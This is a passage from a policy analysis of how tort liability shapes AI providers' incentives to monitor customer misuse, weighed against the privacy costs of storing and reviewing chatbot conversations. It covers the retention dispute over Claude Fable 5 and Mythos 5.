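Ramakrishnan raises a broader version of this concern about developers of the most advanced models. Firms already have commercial reasons not to look too closely for dangers in their own products, and the prospect of lawsuits gives them another. A developer that investigates can cite its diligence as proof of reasonable care. But its records may also help a claimant prove that the model caused the injury and that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

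Lawsuits over toxic chemicals have raised the same problem. Ramakrishnan considers it worse in AI because regulators require makers of many other dangerous products to test them and disclose the risks, while AI developers face no comparable rules. California and New York do, however, require large developers to adopt and publish safety protocols. Most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, so the public relies on them to discover, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

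Ramakrishnan mainly discusses research into what models can do, but one example bears directly on monitoring customers. A developer is choosing between releasing a model's weights for anyone to download and offering access only through an API. If a criminal uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model it was if the criminal downloaded a copy, but may be able to prove it from the logs if the criminal used the API. Because victims must prove causation, the developer has a reason to choose the release it can't monitor, even if that release is more dangerous.

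Ramakrishnan argues that companies would still have reason to avoid monitoring under strict liability. Claimants would have less need of evidence about what the company knew, because they wouldn't have to prove fault, but such evidence would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would also cost the company more, because it would have to pay however careful it had been. In the open-weight example, strict liability would remove the developer's worry that a jury in a negligence case will consider the riskier release careless.

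### Can ignorance itself be negligent?

The best reply to this warning is that a court can treat a failure to monitor as negligence. If 30% of harms can be traced, a provider that negligently fails to monitor pays $15m, while one whose monitoring counts as reasonable care pays only the $8m cost of monitoring, however many harms its logs reveal. Arlen and Kraakman likewise find that liability based on a duty to monitor is better than ordinary strict liability at getting firms to monitor.

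This reply depends on how courts handle causation. If only the four preventable harms count against the provider, its expected liability with 30% tracing is $6m, less than the cost of monitoring. American courts are often more generous to claimants. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States*, in which Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, held that a jury may infer causation when an act is negligent because it increases the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens. Under this approach, all ten victims' claims might reach a jury.

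The provider also has to trust the court to recognise good monitoring. With 80% tracing, it faces $24m in potential damages even after it monitors. If it expects to lose more than about 29% of that in court, it is better off not monitoring. A jury that sees an ignored flag next to a photograph of the victim may give little weight to the thousands of flags that reviewers handled correctly.

Lawsuits can also uncover information that a company would rather keep private. Ramakrishnan discusses the legal scholars Jacob and Shapira's theory that negligence claims are particularly good at uncovering it, because claimants have to investigate how the company behaved. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Bad publicity from such allegations may deter a company more than the damages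 do. But a lawsuit can uncover only what the company recorded or its employees remember, so if the company never investigated a problem, there are no findings to uncover.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives liability a larger role than Ramakrishnan does. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a response to an article Ramakrishnan co-wrote, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the main policy problem that frontier AI creates. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) adds that liability scales with risk and uses the private sector's expertise. These are good reasons to make developers pay for harm, but they don't remove the difficulty Arlen identified, because a developer may know more than any regulator about how to find misuse and still decide that finding it is too expensive.

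### Charging less to firms that look

Arlen and Kraakman propose to solve the problem by charging a firm less if it monitored properly and reported what it found. Suppose a provider that does both pays only a quarter of the harm that victims trace to it. With 80% tracing, it pays $6m instead of $24m. Adding the $8m cost of monitoring brings its total to $14m, against $15m for a provider that doesn't monitor, so it monitors. This saves it only $1m, so it would stop if monitoring cost more than $9m.

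With a discount this large, the provider pays only $6m of the $30m that the six remaining harms cost victims, so it has little reason to invest in other precautions or to drop a feature that causes more harm than it is worth. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that discounts for firms that report themselves or run compliance programmes can increase total harm by making misconduct more profitable.

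Arlen and Kraakman therefore use a different formula, which divides the harm by the firm's chance of detection. A firm that monitors properly pays the lower penalty, $5m ÷ 0.8, or $6.25m for each traced harm. A firm that doesn't monitor is less likely to be detected, so it pays $5m ÷ 0.3, or about $16.7m. The provider then expects to pay $38m if it monitors and $50m if it doesn't, the same as if victims could trace every harm, so it no longer gains by being hard to catch.

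Both penalties exceed the $5m that each victim lost, so the excess would have to come from fines or punitive damages. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, which makes them a poor fit for a provider that monitored properly. Fines are more suitable, and a legislature could lower them to reward monitoring without reducing the victims' compensation.

A provider that discovers a harm nobody else has noticed also needs a reason to report it. Reporting costs it $6.25m. If it stays silent and has a 30% chance of being caught, a $16.7m penalty for concealment costs it only $5m on average. The penalty would have to be at least $20.8m for reporting to cost less.

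Another remedy is to keep the provider's monitoring records out of court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had created such a privilege for companies' environmental audits. In the example, this would hold tracing at 30% for a provider that monitors, but its total cost would be $17m, compared with $15m if it didn't monitor. The privilege would remove one deterrent to monitoring but still leave the provider without a financial reason to do it. It may also protect the poisoner by stopping prosecutors from using the records as evidence. Lawmakers could let prosecutors use the records against everyone except the company that made them, but Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust the authorities to ignore what they had read.

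| Rule | Cost if the provider monitors | Cost if it doesn't | Does it monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based liability | $18m | $0 | No |
| Strict liability, every harm traced | $38m | $50m | Yes |
| Strict liability, logs raise tracing from 30% to 80% | $32m | $15m | No |
| The same, but victims can't use the logs | $17m | $15m | No |
| Negligence with the same tracing, if monitoring always counts as reasonable care | $8m | $15m | Yes |
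| Strict liability with the same tracing, but a provider that monitors pays a quarter | $14m | $15m | Yes |
| Arlen and Kraakman's formula with the same tracing | $38m | $50m | Yes |

The idea of rewarding companies that police themselves has been influential. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen's 1994 article and her article with Kraakman helped bring about the agreements that let American companies avoid or postpone prosecution.

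The discounts in use don't necessarily follow the theory. The US Sentencing Guidelines, which have covered companies since 1991, reduce fines for firms that have effective compliance programmes, report offences and cooperate. Arlen and Kraakman calculated that a large firm might earn only a 50% reduction for reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility, which makes reporting worthwhile only if the firm has at least an even chance of being caught when it stays silent. Arlen (2012) concluded that the guidelines still didn't achieve their aim.

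### Deciding what counts as adequate monitoring

If firms get a discount for proper monitoring, someone has to decide what counts as proper. Arlen and Kraakman argue that a court can ask whether the firm skipped a further step that was worth its cost, without having to design the ideal system. By that test, a provider's monitoring was inadequate if another team of reviewers would have cost $1m a year and prevented one more $5m harm.

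The court still has to estimate how many people the extra step would have stopped and how likely anyone was to detect the harm. Hindsight distorts the second estimate, because courts see only the harms that somebody detected. Arlen and Kraakman also expect courts to find it easier to assess equipment than human effort. An AI provider can easily prove that it ran a classifier on every request, but would have more trouble proving that a reviewer read a flagged conversation carefully.

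Industry practice could supply part of the standard. Lawfare notes that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. But AI providers offer several levels of monitoring. If the standard required 30 days of stored prompts, any provider that agreed to zero data retention (ZDR) would look careless. Accepting checks on each request as it arrives would allow ZDR, but providers would then get no credit for the more expensive work of finding misuse across sessions.

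Firms may also monitor for show. *Organizational Misconduct*, a law article on corporate compliance, describes how American courts and agencies typically judge a company's care by whether it had internal structures meant to detect wrongdoing. A provider could satisfy that test with a classifier set to flag almost nothing. Suppose this sham costs $1m a year, stops no harm and leaves tracing at 30%. If it earns the provider the quarter-price discount, the total cost is $4.75m, compared with $14m for real monitoring. A discount that courts grant too easily could therefore be worse than no discount, because it would reward sham monitoring.

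Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, oppose exempting a company from liability just because its compliance programme appears effective. An outside auditor could test a provider's monitoring by opening accounts, simulating misuse, and counting how much the provider caught. This would measure results instead of paperwork, though a provider might learn to recognise the auditor's accounts.

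Arlen and Kraakman offer a simpler rule under which the court divides the harm by the actual chance of detection, without judging the firm's monitoring. The provider then gains nothing from the sham, because tracing stays at 30% and the penalty stays at $16.7m per traced harm. It would pay $51m, including the $1m it wasted on the sham. But the rule gives firms too little reason to report harms they have already discovered. It also fails when monitoring works only by frightening people who can't see whether it is happening, though this second weakness matters less for an AI provider that blocks requests directly.

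The conditions for a discount can also make firms monitor too much. If a provider earns the full discount only by reporting a harm before anyone else finds it, it will pay for extra surveillance to be first, even when that surveillance prevents no harm. Arlen and Kraakman generally prefer to reward a firm that monitored properly and honestly found nothing. They would also often give separate discounts for monitoring and reporting, so a firm that fears losing one still has a reason to earn the other.

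### Safe harbours for AI developers

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it meets conditions that lawmakers set in advance. This spares courts some of the work of deciding what care was adequate. It could also give providers the assurance they need to keep records. American lawmakers have many AI proposals to choose from. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

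The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from certain civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The bill doesn't make protection depend on monitoring for misuse. Because developers would also have to update their documentation after discovering significant new failures, the bill could give them a small reason not to look for those failures.

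Early versions of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models. A certified developer would have had an advantage in defending lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The certifier could have required usage monitoring, and it would have had more technical knowledge than a jury. But if developers could choose among competing certifiers, a lenient one might attract the most business.

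Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. California's two-year session closed in 2026, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that doesn't pass before its session ends has to start again.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalizing developers that don't look for harm they may have caused. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would pay extra damages to the victim or the government if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Similar penalties could apply to a developer that hadn't hired credible independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers might be personally liable for the same failure.

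Extra damages could persuade the provider in the example to monitor without any discount. With 80% tracing, monitoring costs it $32m in total, so it would choose to monitor if the damages it owed without monitoring rose from $5m to more than about $10.7m per traced harm. Unlike the quarter-price rule, this leaves victims' compensation intact, but it would have little effect on a start-up that couldn't pay even the original $5m. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully correct the incentive to stay ignorant, and wants a law that requires developers to investigate risks and gives independent parties the power to check that they have done so.

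## The privacy case against provider monitoring

Chatbot logs that might show how a poisoner used the service also contain the conversations of its other users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. A provider that fears liability has a reason to search all of these conversations for the few wrongdoers, and little reason to consider the privacy that everyone else loses.

### What people tell chatbots

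Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed health topics with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances.

Users often identify themselves too. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot repeatedly saw names, phone numbers and email addresses. One found personal information in more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week. Users had typed some of it, and Meta had supplied some alongside the chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, though it lets them see certain personal information on personalisation projects.

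A conversation can reveal more than a web search because people explain their situation. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might tell a chatbot when he is out of the house and where she intends to go. Her account of his threats could easily get the conversation flagged, and if it leaked, he could find her.

People who expect someone to read their conversations may also stop having them, which is known as a chilling effect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. Reading those articles was legal, so some of the lost readers were probably students or people following the news. A chilling effect could even make violence more likely. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might not tell a chatbot about them if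 he expects a visit from the police, and the chatbot then can't steer him toward help.

It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. Unlike a government, which can arrest people, a provider can usually only close an account or make a referral. Tran and colleagues' respondents discussed their health even though they considered the conversations sensitive. This might mean that monitoring doesn't deter people or that they don't know about it. Comparing what users ask before and after a provider announces new monitoring would help settle which explanation is right.

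### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning violence. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep 90% of the true ones. These numbers are invented and generous to the provider.

| | Planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
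| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 100,000 |
| Still flagged after human review | 81 | About 1,000 |

Only about 1 in 13 of the remaining cases involves a real plotter. The reviewers have read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people, and 19 of the 100 plotters have escaped detection.

Catching more plotters barely improves these odds. If the classifier caught all 100, about 1 in 12 of the cases left after review would be real. But if it wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent users instead of 0.1%, only about 100 innocent people would remain after review, and nearly half of the cases would be real. A provider can usually reduce false flags by raising the classifier's threshold for flagging someone, but the classifier then misses more plotters, so a provider that fears being sued over missed plotters will be reluctant to raise it.

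Whether 1 in 13 is good enough depends on what the provider does next. The process has raised the probability that a user is planning violence about 75,000-fold, from one in a million. That is ample reason to refuse a request for help with a weapon. If the provider referred all the remaining cases to the police, the police would visit about 12 innocent people for each plotter. Many people would accept that if each visit to a plotter prevented a murder. It is harder to accept if the police can do little with a vague report, or if a visit to someone in a mental health crisis goes badly.

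If the 0.1% error rate applies each month and the errors affect different people each time, reviewers will read the conversations of 1.2 million innocent users a year.

Liability could also push a provider to skip the human review. Before review, about 1 flag in 1,100 is real. If the provider must pay $5m whenever someone it flagged but didn't report later hurts someone, each unreported flag costs it about $4,500 on average. If reporting a user costs $50 and ends the provider's responsibility, the cheapest policy is to report everyone the classifier flags. The police would then receive about 100,000 reports, of which 90 are real.

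### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

Banks are in much the same position, because the law requires them to report customers' suspicious transactions. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how heavier penalties can make those reports less informative. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction and receives a high or low signal, sometimes wrong, of whether it is money laundering. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

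A bank will report even a low-signal transaction if

*probability of laundering × probability that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of reporting*

As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal will be high for 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 of the innocent ones. If the bank reports only these, 1 in 12 reports will identify laundering. Of the 8,920 low-signal transactions, only 10 are laundering. But if the government uncovers a tenth of unreported laundering and each report costs the bank $50, the bank will report the low-signal transactions too once the fine for failing to report laundering exceeds $446,000. The government then receives 10,000 reports, of which 1 in 100 identifies laundering, and knows no more about whom to investigate than it would with no reports.

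As fines rise, prosecutions increase at first and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the "information Laffer curve", after the idea that raising tax rates too far reduces revenue. When fines are very high, society is worse off than with no fines, because banks pay for monitoring and reporting that lead to no additional prosecutions. In the model, the best fine is also lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder, which already raises the bank's chance of being fined.

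American data from the period fit the model. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while fines rose steeply. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN, the federal agency that collects the reports, worried that banks were filing them whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But prosecutions also depend on prosecutors' budgets and priorities, so the decline is only weak evidence that the reports had become less useful.

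Italian evidence is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they didn't. Inspections led banks to file more reports, mainly when the authorities followed up with some kind of action, and high-quality reports increased along with low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure helps, and suggests that Italy had not reached the point where more pressure backfires.

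American banks and other firms filed a record 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Some are clearly useful. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) reports that, over two years, more than 87% of the investigations that the IRS's criminal branch recommended for prosecution had a related filing. But that figure includes routine reports of large cash transactions, and it doesn't show how many of the millions of other reports anyone used.

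An AI provider could avoid some of this problem by sending the police the conversation and an estimate of how likely the danger is, since Takáts's result depends on banks being unable to convey what they know in a short report. But fuller reports would expose more private material about people, most of whom are innocent. Takáts's remedies are lower fines, a fine-free period for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for each report. A fee would discourage providers from reporting people on weak evidence, though the money would go to the government, not to anyone wrongly reported.

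### What happens to stored conversations

Once a provider has stored conversations, people other than its own reviewers can demand them. The clearest example is The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, which has nothing to do with violent misuse. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), and applied even to chats that users had deleted. The order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and it didn't affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and answers.

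OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). In October 2025, however, OpenAI said it would keep a limited set of user data from April to September because the Times was still demanding it. A user who deleted a conversation in June 2025 therefore could not be sure it was gone.

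OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the news publishers later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, reasoning that the other conversations could help show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers.

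District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but found that three safeguards protected them well enough: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying information, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the logs. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, which Stein distinguished because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. That reasoning would apply to almost any conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI says that it has complied with the order and that Wang and the Times had relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in litigation.

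Removing identifying information from logs doesn't fully protect privacy, because a detailed story can identify someone without a name. Removing more makes the logs less useful as evidence. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that it had withheld datasets and logs. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), adds an allegation that OpenAI already held about 78 million anonymised conversations and had used them to gauge how far it was infringing other people's rights. If that is true, a collection that OpenAI assembled partly to understand its own legal exposure became something its opponents could demand.

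OpenAI's critics blame the company for having so much data to hand over. The law lecturer Ryan Kriger argued in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. OpenAI keeps some of it because users want to return to old chats. But it also keeps API logs to look for abuse, and the criticism applies directly to that monitoring.

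### Monitoring and legal privilege

A provider's right to monitor can weaken its users' legal position even when nobody reads their conversations. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the defendant in a securities fraud case had used Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers. FBI agents found 31 of the resulting documents on devices they seized, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026). Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the documents because they qualified for neither attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer, nor work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

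Anthropic's privacy policy contributed to Judge Rakoff's ruling that Heppner's communications with Claude weren't privileged, but it wasn't decisive. Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY Rules That AI Generated Documents Are Not Privileged* (2026) quotes Rakoff as saying that Claude is not an attorney and "that alone disposes of Heppner's claim of privilege". Rakoff also found that the communications weren't confidential, a finding that Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) says relied heavily on the policy. The policy let Anthropic retain prompts and outputs, train models on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. According to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections*, the work-product claim failed because Heppner hadn't prepared the documents at his lawyers' direction.

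A stricter privacy policy would therefore not have saved Heppner's claim to attorney-client privilege. It could matter if a lawyer had told the client to use the chatbot. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the ruling did not decide that situation or what effect a different provider's policy would have. The foundation also contrasts *Heppner* with a Michigan ruling from earlier in 2026 on a litigant without a lawyer who used ChatGPT.

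Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose the privilege. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result. The confidentiality finding seems the weakest part of the ruling, since email companies also reserve rights to scan and disclose messages, yet lawyers email their clients every day without losing the privilege. If other courts adopt that finding, a clause that lets a provider investigate abuse could help prosecutors obtain the conversations of people the provider never suspected.

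### Privacy lawsuits

In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The news site 404 Media had recently reported on Project Lily, in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real conversations.

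In Project Lily, contractors rate ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can evaluate its models, not to monitor misuse. Constantin (2026) explains in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they don't see usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used it for and where they may live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but acknowledges in its documentation that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

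The lawsuit is still relevant to safety monitoring, because someone who objects to a stranger reading their conversation may object whether the stranger is rating the answer or trying to identify a murderer. A provider would have a better defence for safety reviews if it had clearly disclosed them and limited them to flagged material.

Other privacy suits could be expensive. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a growing number of American class actions over generative AI, with rulings for both sides. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a federal court in California refused in November 2025 to dismiss a claim about software that recorded consumers' calls to a business. The claim relied on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. A May 2026 complaint over tracking code in ChatGPT cites the same law, according to PPC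 Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026).

Suppose 10,000 of the roughly 100,000 innocent users in the earlier example live in California, and each wins $5,000 because a reviewer read their conversation unlawfully. The provider owes $50m, as much as it would for ten $5m injuries. Privacy liability on this scale would make the provider weigh some of the harm to users that it could otherwise ignore.

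The provider's easiest response, however, is to rewrite its terms. If users agree that software and staff may examine their conversations, many of these claims become much harder to win. The new terms give users no more privacy, and *Heppner* suggests they may leave users with less, because a court can cite them as proof that users never expected confidentiality.

### Data-protection limits in Europe

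European law makes it harder for a provider to allow new uses of customers' data by rewriting its terms. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has to collect personal data for specified purposes and can't later use it for an incompatible one. A provider that stores conversations to detect violence can't simply reuse them for advertising. Companies can be tempted to reuse data in this way, as General Motors was in the United States when it sold data on how its customers drove.

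The provider also needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Without a specific legal duty to monitor, it would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which may include preventing crime or protecting itself from lawsuits. The monitoring must be necessary for that interest, meaning the provider couldn't reasonably achieve the same thing less intrusively, and users' rights must not outweigh the interest. Information about health, religion or sex life, which is common in chatbot conversations, receives extra protection.

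The result of the necessity test depends on the kind of monitoring. Checking each request for signs of violence and then discarding it is relatively easy to justify. A provider that stores every conversation for 30 days would need to show that it can't otherwise catch serious misuse, such as an attack spread over many sessions. Keeping everyone's conversations for years in case someone sues would be very hard to defend, though keeping the record of one flagged account might be easier to defend.

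Providers must also tell people what they are doing with their data. Constantin points to *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's highest court held in September 2025 that this duty applies when the company collects the data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify anyone. OpenAI therefore can't avoid the duty by removing names before contractors see a conversation.

None of this bans monitoring, but regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for serious breaches. That gives a provider a financial reason to consider the privacy of people who will never sue.

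### Does automated review solve the problem?

Supporters of monitoring reply that a classifier doesn't gossip or recognise a neighbour, as a human reader might, and that most people accept software that scans their email for spam. In the earlier example, no human ever reads the conversations of 99.9% of users. The classifier also makes human review far more productive. Reviewers who read the conversations of 100,000 randomly chosen users would have about a one in ten chance of finding a plotter, whereas 100,000 flagged users would include 90 plotters.

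The comparison is a strong argument against random human reading. It is less informative about the innocent people the classifier selects, who aren't a random sample of users. Some are crime novelists, but others are victims of abuse or people frightened by their own thoughts, who may have the most to lose if a stranger reads what they wrote. The classifier could also select the same people month after month.

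The reply also assumes that the provider looks for only a few kinds of misuse. OpenAI's policy had 46 restrictions in 2024. If a separate classifier enforced each one with the same 0.1% error rate, and each wrongly flagged different people, reviewers would read the conversations of about 4.6 million innocent users. Human review stays narrow only if the provider limits it to the most serious dangers, and each new lawsuit gives the provider a reason to add another category.

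In the example, the reviewers intrude on about 100,000 innocent people but clear 99,000 of them. Removing the reviewers would avoid that intrusion, but all of those people would then face whatever penalty the provider attached to a flag. Refusing one request without a human check may be tolerable, but closing someone's account or calling the police without one is not.

Automated review does least to address the privacy risks of storing conversations. The preservation order in the Times case covered conversations that no classifier had flagged, and the publishers' sample of 20 million included people whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing. A provider can avoid most of that exposure by examining each request as it arrives and discarding whatever it doesn't flag, as the experience of OpenAI's ZDR customers shows. But it then lacks the stored traffic it needs to recognise a plan that someone develops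 over several weeks through questions that each look innocent.

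## The business customer's case for keeping control of its data

Many businesses want their AI provider to discard their prompts and let them look for misuse themselves. They think the customer should keep and examine the records of how its people use a model, and take responsibility for what it finds or misses. One reason is that the customer knows more about its users. If someone at a bank asks a model dozens of questions about breaking into the bank's own network, the provider can't tell whether that person is a criminal or a consultant hired to test the bank's defences, but the bank can find out with one phone call. The bank can also discipline a single employee, whereas a provider that suspends the bank's account stops everyone's work.

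Large companies have long monitored their own staff for insider threats, as Anthropic's September 2026 announcement *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges. Making the customer liable would give it more reason to monitor, as liability does for the operators in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

Banks, law firms and hospitals also owe confidentiality to their clients and patients, and that duty is harder to honour when another company holds the data.

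### What a bank, a law firm and a hospital risk

A bank might use a model to analyse a takeover that its client hasn't announced. An employee of the provider who read the prompt could buy shares in the target company before the price rose. The bank might also ask the model to help draft a suspicious activity report. With few exceptions, American law forbids banks to reveal that such a report exists, so the bank would be reluctant to let the provider's employees read the draft.

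Storing prompts with a provider creates work for a business even if nobody reads them. Businesses told Anthropic that when they add a vendor that holds their data, they have to notify all their customers and update contracts. They also have internal rules on how to store and audit sensitive material.

A law firm risks weakening its clients' legal privilege if its AI provider can read or store its prompts. The *Heppner* ruling, in which Anthropic's privacy policy counted against the defendant, concerned a client acting on his own. But an opponent could still argue that privilege is weaker when the provider's staff have a right to read a lawyer's prompts. If the provider stores copies, the opponent could also demand documents from the provider as well as the firm. Anthropic reduces this second risk by promising in its *Commercial Terms of Service* to notify the customer of a legally required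 disclosure, unless the law forbids notice, and to help the customer resist or narrow the disclosure.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, allows a hospital to send patients' records to an AI provider if a written agreement binds the provider to protect them. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI prohibited customers from processing patients' health information unless they had signed a healthcare addendum, and warned that some of its services weren't designed for such information. Even with such an agreement, any stored copy of the records can leak, and the hospital may then have to notify thousands of patients.

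Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that these firms objected to who would do the reviewing. They don't necessarily object to human review itself. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, inside information or reports on drug safety, and the firms already employ people with the necessary training and clearance.

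### The 2026 dispute over data retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was generally available, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to approved partners. Anthropic designated both as "Covered Models", its term for models capable enough to pose elevated risk if people misuse them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* required these models' prompts and outputs to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds, and ruled out zero data retention (ZDR).

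Anthropic already stored consumers' chats and most businesses' traffic, so the change affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). They could keep ZDR if they stayed with older models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* said the rule overrode earlier ZDR agreements, which was true for any customer that wanted the new models.

Anthropic said it retained data because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* also promised limits on access. Employees could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing, and their tools prevented them from copying it. The current version is looser. It gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when staff may read a conversation, and it omits the promise about copying. A bank's compliance department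 can object to this even if it trusts Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic can redefine what counts as harm without asking the bank.

Within a day, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. The Free Press Journal notes that Microsoft kept selling the model to its own customers. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests because they would have exposed its private questions.

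Anthropic says that regulated firms "found it difficult" to use models with data retention. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, makes the less plausible claim that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks, including the GDPR. That is too strong, since the GDPR lets a company use outside firms to process personal data under a suitable contract.

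In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic called its data-logging rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers". It said the rule could seriously hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, but was essential for stopping attacks that span multiple requests.

OpenAI chose not to follow Anthropic. On 19 August, it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that eligible API customers would keep zero data retention on its most capable models. It nevertheless agreed with Anthropic about the danger. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. OpenAI was still testing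 a system called Private Safety Processing, which would look for such patterns without letting its staff read the prompts.

On 1 September, Anthropic changed course and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Under EFS, customers would keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, and any alerts would go to their own staff. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention (ZDR).

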